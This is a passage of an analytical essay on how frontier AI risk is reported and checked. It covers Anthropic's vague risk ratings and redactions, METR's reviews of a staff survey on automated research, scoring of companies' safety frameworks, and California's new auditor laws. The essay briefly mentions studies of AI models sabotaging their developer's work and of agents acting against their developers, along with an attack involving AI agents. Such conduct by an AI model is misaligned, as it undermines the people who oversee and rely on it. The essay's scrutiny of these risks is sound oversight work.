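The words can also stay the same while the risk changes. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers learn that the risk rose, but not whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold. Even careful readers can lose track of the ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", although February's table lists it as "very low".

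thezvi observes that Anthropic has no strict definitions of these terms, and would himself be inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". It's impossible to tell how much of this disagreement is about the danger and how much is about the word.

Intelligence agencies have faced this problem too. In 1951 American analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent of the CIA later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

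The range matters more when the harm could be enormous. Anthropic gives a rough size for the sabotage it worries about, an increase of half or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. But it gives no similar figure for how likely the sabotage is, so readers can't compare the risk with any tolerance. Probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 might both reasonably be called low, but few people would accept them under the same conditions. Anthropic's policy also attaches no consequence to a change in the rating, so readers can't tell from the rating how much the risk would have to grow before the company acted differently.

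Anthropic could define each word as a wide numerical band, as Wisakanto and colleagues do for likelihood, even if it reasonably objects that it can't defend a precise number. If "low" covered a hundredfold range, readers would still know roughly what Anthropic was claiming, and the company would have to notice when one of its estimates moved into another band.

### Secrecy and the ability to check

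A full record can be dangerous to publish, but sometimes only until the problems it describes are fixed. Anthropic wrote in August that, before April, someone planning an attack could probably have obtained a contractor job that gave them access to models without the biological filters. Publishing this in March would have shown attackers how to get that access. By August, Anthropic had fixed the problem, so the disclosure mainly helped other developers look for similar gaps.

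Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its Risk Reports for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and try to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and they can object if the public version is misleading. SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe and justify what they remove, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

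A company can also use these reasons to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell when it does. Anthropic used its model Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the August report with internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, the model's comments criticized Anthropic for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment when it could have published a more abstract account. The comments also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed over raising the misalignment rating. Anthropic published the comments and called the criticisms fair, but left the incident out.

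The disagreement among senior staff belongs in a record's entry on dissent, and it is hard to see how publishing it could help an attacker. An attacker would also gain little from most of the specimen, such as the tolerance, the date of the threshold, the width of a confidence interval or who approved the release. The dangerous details are mostly in the test questions, the exact steps of an attack and the weaknesses of the safeguards. So a company has a weak case if it cites public safety as its reason for omitting its tolerance or the meaning of its ratings.

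A company can let a few outsiders read dangerous details that it withholds from the public. Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text from its pilot risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February report, and METR tried to indicate where nonpublic evidence had influenced its conclusions.

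A company can also keep its threshold and planned tests private and later prove that it didn't change them after seeing the results. Before testing a model, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the document that describes them. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the document, so once the details were safe to release, anyone could check the document against it.

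## Checking the reasoning from outside

A cryptographic hash can prove that a developer kept its threshold fixed, but someone still has to judge whether the threshold made sense. Reviewers who took no part in the decision can do this by testing the developer's record, if the developer lets them see enough of it.

### How to test a record

A reviewer of the specimen record in the invented example would first check whether each entry supports the next. The requirement of nine successes in ten attempts fits the experts' estimates if the experts were imagining a reliable model. The figure of 200 attempted attacks a year is weaker because it comes from incident reports, and victims often don't disclose attacks.

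The reviewer would then vary the assumptions to see which ones the decision depends on. In the bad case, the developer expects $37 million of added harm a year to remain after safeguards, compared with a tolerance of $50 million. The harm would stay within the tolerance if there were up to a third more attempts than the developer recorded, or if each attack cost up to a third more. But if the model itself leads criminals to try more often, a much smaller increase, from 200 attempts to 231, would be enough to exceed the tolerance, because all the harm from those extra attempts counts as added harm. The developer has promised to watch for such an increase but has no evidence about how likely it is, so a reviewer should ask about that first.

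Missing evidence is harder to find than a weak step in the reasoning. A reviewer can look for it by asking what someone who thought the model was dangerous would have wanted to measure. Here that person would probably have asked for a second test of the same ability, or a study of people using the model.

The reviewer should also judge the argument separately from its conclusion. Suppose the police had arrested most of the criminals in question shortly before the release. The reviewer could then agree that the release was safe and still find that the record didn't justify that conclusion. This matters because the developer will probably reuse the argument for its next model, when there may be no such arrests to reduce the risk.

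### METR's review of a "very low" risk

METR faced this situation in spring 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research "very low". The worry is that AI systems able to do research by themselves could speed up technical fields enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or could cause catastrophic harm themselves if they had dangerous goals. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to fully automating research in important fields, and considered this enough to call the risk low. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields.

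Most of Anthropic's tests could no longer support the argument. The model had saturated, or come close to saturating, most of the tests in one internal set of AI research tasks. On another set, a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but it scored 0.613. The person who designed the tests had set that limit by judgment. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady.

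The finding therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months and with better tools, and reported that none believed it met the threshold. Staff said the model could not manage vague, week-long tasks and lacked the context about the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

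METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The most serious was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 49% would have ticked the same box. Even a unanimous result would have been consistent with a chance close to 50%, which few people would call very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

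Five of the 16 initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign that anyone had put strong pressure on them, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, and correcting only the mistakes that overstate risk makes a model look safer.

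One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but the Risk Report had counted them among those who thought the model fell short. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, and staff read in its opening line that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor issues, but the sample leaves a lot of room for error. If the 16 had been a random selection of technical staff, the five original dissenters would be consistent with 14% to 56%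 of all technical staff dissenting.

METR recommended a bigger survey, which would reduce that error. But asking 200 people instead of 16 would not remove a mistake that most of them share, and METR doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because of what it learned from randomised trials of developers' productivity. It is especially sceptical of guesses about what a model people have barely used could do with better tools.

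Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. In METR's example, AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people still choose the direction. Anthropic's own threshold covered systems that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Its case for a very low risk dealt mainly with full automation, and its only direct evidence about acceleration was the tracking in which Anthropic had low confidence. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing acceleration. METR had identified a gap that soon mattered, though the February rating could still have been right, because it concerned weaker models.

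METR also wanted a reason to believe that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons biology. METR thought this was probably true, but Anthropic had asserted it without giving a reason.

METR rated the main claims separately for the quality of the reasoning and for whether it agreed with them:

| Anthropic's claim, paraphrased | Quality of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
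|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

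METR was unsure about the second claim, which connects the first to the third, but agreed with the third because it had other evidence. It had measured the length of software tasks that various Claude models could complete, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's confidential answers also reassured METR, but were not enough by themselves. METR would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original Risk Report.

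Much of this reassurance comes from months of uneventful use after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. That evidence can show that the release was safe, but it wasn't available to justify the release at the time. For a more capable model, the developer again needs an argument that works before release.

In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger of the same model undermining the company's work, METR also agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak.

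### The two versions of the review

METR started work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions of its review on 27 April. The original version assesses the Risk Report as it stood that day, and the updated version as METR expected Anthropic to revise it.

The updated version drops two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, which METR had rated a significant issue, and to restore the word "modest". The survey had asked about modest improvements to the software around the model, but the Risk Report left the word out, which slightly overstated how reassuring the answers were. With these changes, METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR had classed the point about "modest" as a minor flaw in the reasoning. All its other objections to the reasoning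 stayed, because they concerned the survey itself rather than how Anthropic described it.

METR published both versions in May and recommended that people read the original. Someone who read only the updated one would learn about the miscount from a footnote and an appendix. Publishing both also lets readers see what the review changed, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had quietly corrected its text before METR published anything.

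These corrections are Anthropic's clearest response to the review. Anthropic faced the same shortage of tests in its August Risk Report. The Next Web reports that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered improvements. This time Anthropic addressed acceleration directly, judging that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

Nobody was required to review that judgment. On 29 April, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review, but the Trust did not request one for the August report. thezvi thinks it should "at minimum" do so next time.

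### Scoring published policies

A review like METR's takes weeks and needs the company's cooperation. Researchers can score published policies faster and without that cooperation, so they can compare many companies at once.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria from the scheme of Campos and colleagues, which pairs risk indicators with control indicators. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement. A company that thinks its score is unfair can therefore dispute a specific judgment.

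The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It came to 51% overall, but varied a great deal by subject:

| Subject | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
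| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The last row covers setting a risk tolerance and turning it into thresholds. A company could get most of the way to better governance by copying its competitors, but copying would hardly help it justify its thresholds, because no competitor has a better justification. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Most also scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified.

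The percentages depend on a particular idea of good risk management, so a company with good reasons for avoiding numerical tolerances would still lose marks. Campos and Papadatos helped to write both the scheme and the study that applies it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. They scored whether a commitment was present, which is easier to establish than whether it was good.

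The Future of Life Institute examined risk tolerance at eight companies against Measure 4.1 of the EU Code, without giving percentages. It found no published framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. It read the 2025 policies of the other five, which described most thresholds in words. Anthropic and OpenAI attached safeguards to each threshold. Meta attached a decision (release, do not release, or stop development) to each of its three levels but had no matching measures of how well safeguards work. xAI had numerical limits but did not tie them to any threat scenario or particular safeguard.

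A scorer who counted only numerical limits would have ranked xAI first, but one who looked for a connection between danger and protection would have ranked it near the bottom, so the reasons behind a score are more useful than the score itself.

Scores of this kind measure what a company has promised, and so what outsiders can hold it to, but not what it does. Anthropic's framework scored highest of the twelve, but its biological filters did not run on its contractors' platforms for nearly a year, which nobody could have learned from reading the policy. Scores can also understate what a company does. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons capabilities that concerned it and shared the list only with selected organisations. A scorer who sees only the public policy can't give credit for unpublished work like this.

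Regulation may widen the gap between policy and practice. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because a precise promise is easier to prove broken than a vague one, a company's lawyers might advise it to describe less in its framework than it does in practice. Its score would then fall even though its practice had not changed.

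### What a reviewer needs

Outsiders can examine a company's practice only if the company gives them access, at least until a law compels it to. When Anthropic commissions an external review under its current policy, it must give reviewers the Risk Report with no redactions except those needed to obey the law or protect the company's legal rights. Every section has to go to at least one reviewer, but Anthropic may divide the sections among specialists. This makes sense for technical detail, since few organisations understand both virology and AI research. But it may also mean that no outsider reads the whole report, and a specialist who sees only one section can't notice if "low" means something different in another.

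A reviewer can also read the full report without seeing the evidence behind it. The section that METR reviewed had no redactions, but it relied on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not inspect. METR received the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some monitoring results. For an earlier review of a pilot report, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees. All of this material came from the company under review, so METR had to rely partly on that company's honesty. METR's own tests of Claude were valuable because they did not depend on Anthropic's account.

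Anthropic's rule on when a review is compulsory overlooks this difference. Two conditions must both hold:

- the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research;
- the public version is "significantly redacted", so that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or the Trust decides whether the second condition holds. But even an unredacted report can leave readers unable to judge its conclusions if it summarises weak evidence in a sentence, as happened with the February survey. Such a report would not require an outside review even if it covered a highly capable model.

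The rule may soon apply for the first time, because Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. But the rule depends on whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the company's November declaration was about the expected pace of progress, so Anthropic may have to decide which of its models count.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. They need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors must also have no close personal relationship with anyone at the company. The policy also excludes teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

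The last condition is difficult to meet because testing a frontier model is expensive and the developer controls access to it. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident, an attack involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The credits were not a fee, and METR could not easily have paid for them itself. Still, a reviewer that needs such help for its next investigation has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Public funding or a legal right of access would weaken that incentive.

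Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Reviewers therefore have no formal part in the current decision, though they can embarrass the company or influence its next decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

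METR's review of the February report took 52 days from its official start to the final versions. During that time, Anthropic produced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR had to state that its findings did not apply to the new model. When a review takes longer than the time between model releases, the reviewer will usually be assessing the previous model.

**The right to publish.** Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review and, because the process was still a pilot, veto its publication. It did neither. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to get the rest published. If companies used vetoes, the public would see only the more favourable reviews. Anthropic reduced the danger of a review being suppressed unnoticed by letting METR say publicly throughout that one was under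 way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared.

METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only, and Anthropic's policy now comes close to this. The policy lets reviewers publish anything, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review, except confidential information. METR obtained similar terms for a larger exercise examining the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acting against their developers. According to METR's posts, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement lets readers who can't see the evidence know whether the missing parts mattered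 to the reviewer's conclusions.

### Why developers limit access

Some of developers' reasons for withholding material are good. In its report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and the need to protect commercial secrets. Meta likewise withheld details of how an attacker could carry out Meta's threat scenarios. A company may also be bound by export controls or by contracts with other firms. Reviews also take up staff time. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for its review of the sabotage report.

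Most of these reasons for withholding text are much weaker when the only readers are a few reviewers who have agreed to keep it secret. Anthropic's policy reflects this by barring the company from withholding text from reviewers merely because it is sensitive or might leak. The reviewers can then judge the public redactions, considering how much the company removed, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether it fairly weighed those reasons against the public's interest, and whether the removed text affects any disagreement they have with the company.

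Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. The best evidence about automated research includes how quickly a company's algorithms improve and how much it spends on different parts of its research. METR recommended that Anthropic report measures of this kind because they could give earlier warning than a survey. But competitors would also learn a great deal from them. A company could give the figures to a reviewer and publish only the reviewer's conclusion, but readers would have to trust the reviewer as well.

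### Verification in California

All these arrangements are voluntary, and a company that dislikes its reviews can stop commissioning them. SB 53 made companies legally answerable for their published frameworks. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law had no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

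California has since begun to set up outside checks through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes them as a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of auditors. The state has until January 2028 to certify the verification organisations, according to The Next Web. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry must exist by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits covered by the law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California's rules might conflict with national and international standards that were still being developed.

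In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, published advice on putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that because companies hold much of the expertise, the state should trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. This gives regulators information before they commit to detailed rules that AI might quickly make obsolete.

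For the checking to work, Singer and colleagues want California to:

- strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and assess companies' claims;
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could set off a very rapid rise in capabilities.

They also identify choices the state must make early, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They expect these choices to matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

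The third proposal concerns the same danger METR examined, and METR's experience shows why the first proposal is urgent. If the tests have saturated and the only remaining evidence is a staff survey, an official without independent results can do little more than ask the company for a better survey.

Finding independent people to do the work will also be difficult. The Carnegie report discloses that one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic and that one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. Such moves are unsurprising in a small field and don't discredit the advice, but a certification system will have to draw on the same few experts.

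The new laws may also lead auditors to check a company's procedures rather than its reasoning, which is harder to check. They define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Anthropic's policy already provides for a similar outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were right. Such an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had carried out its survey, written its report and had the right people approve it, without asking whether answers of "below 50%" can support a rating of "very low".

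The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessments could miss the most serious risks and protect AI companies more than people. A certificate of compliance could protect companies in this way if the public took it as proof that a model was safe.
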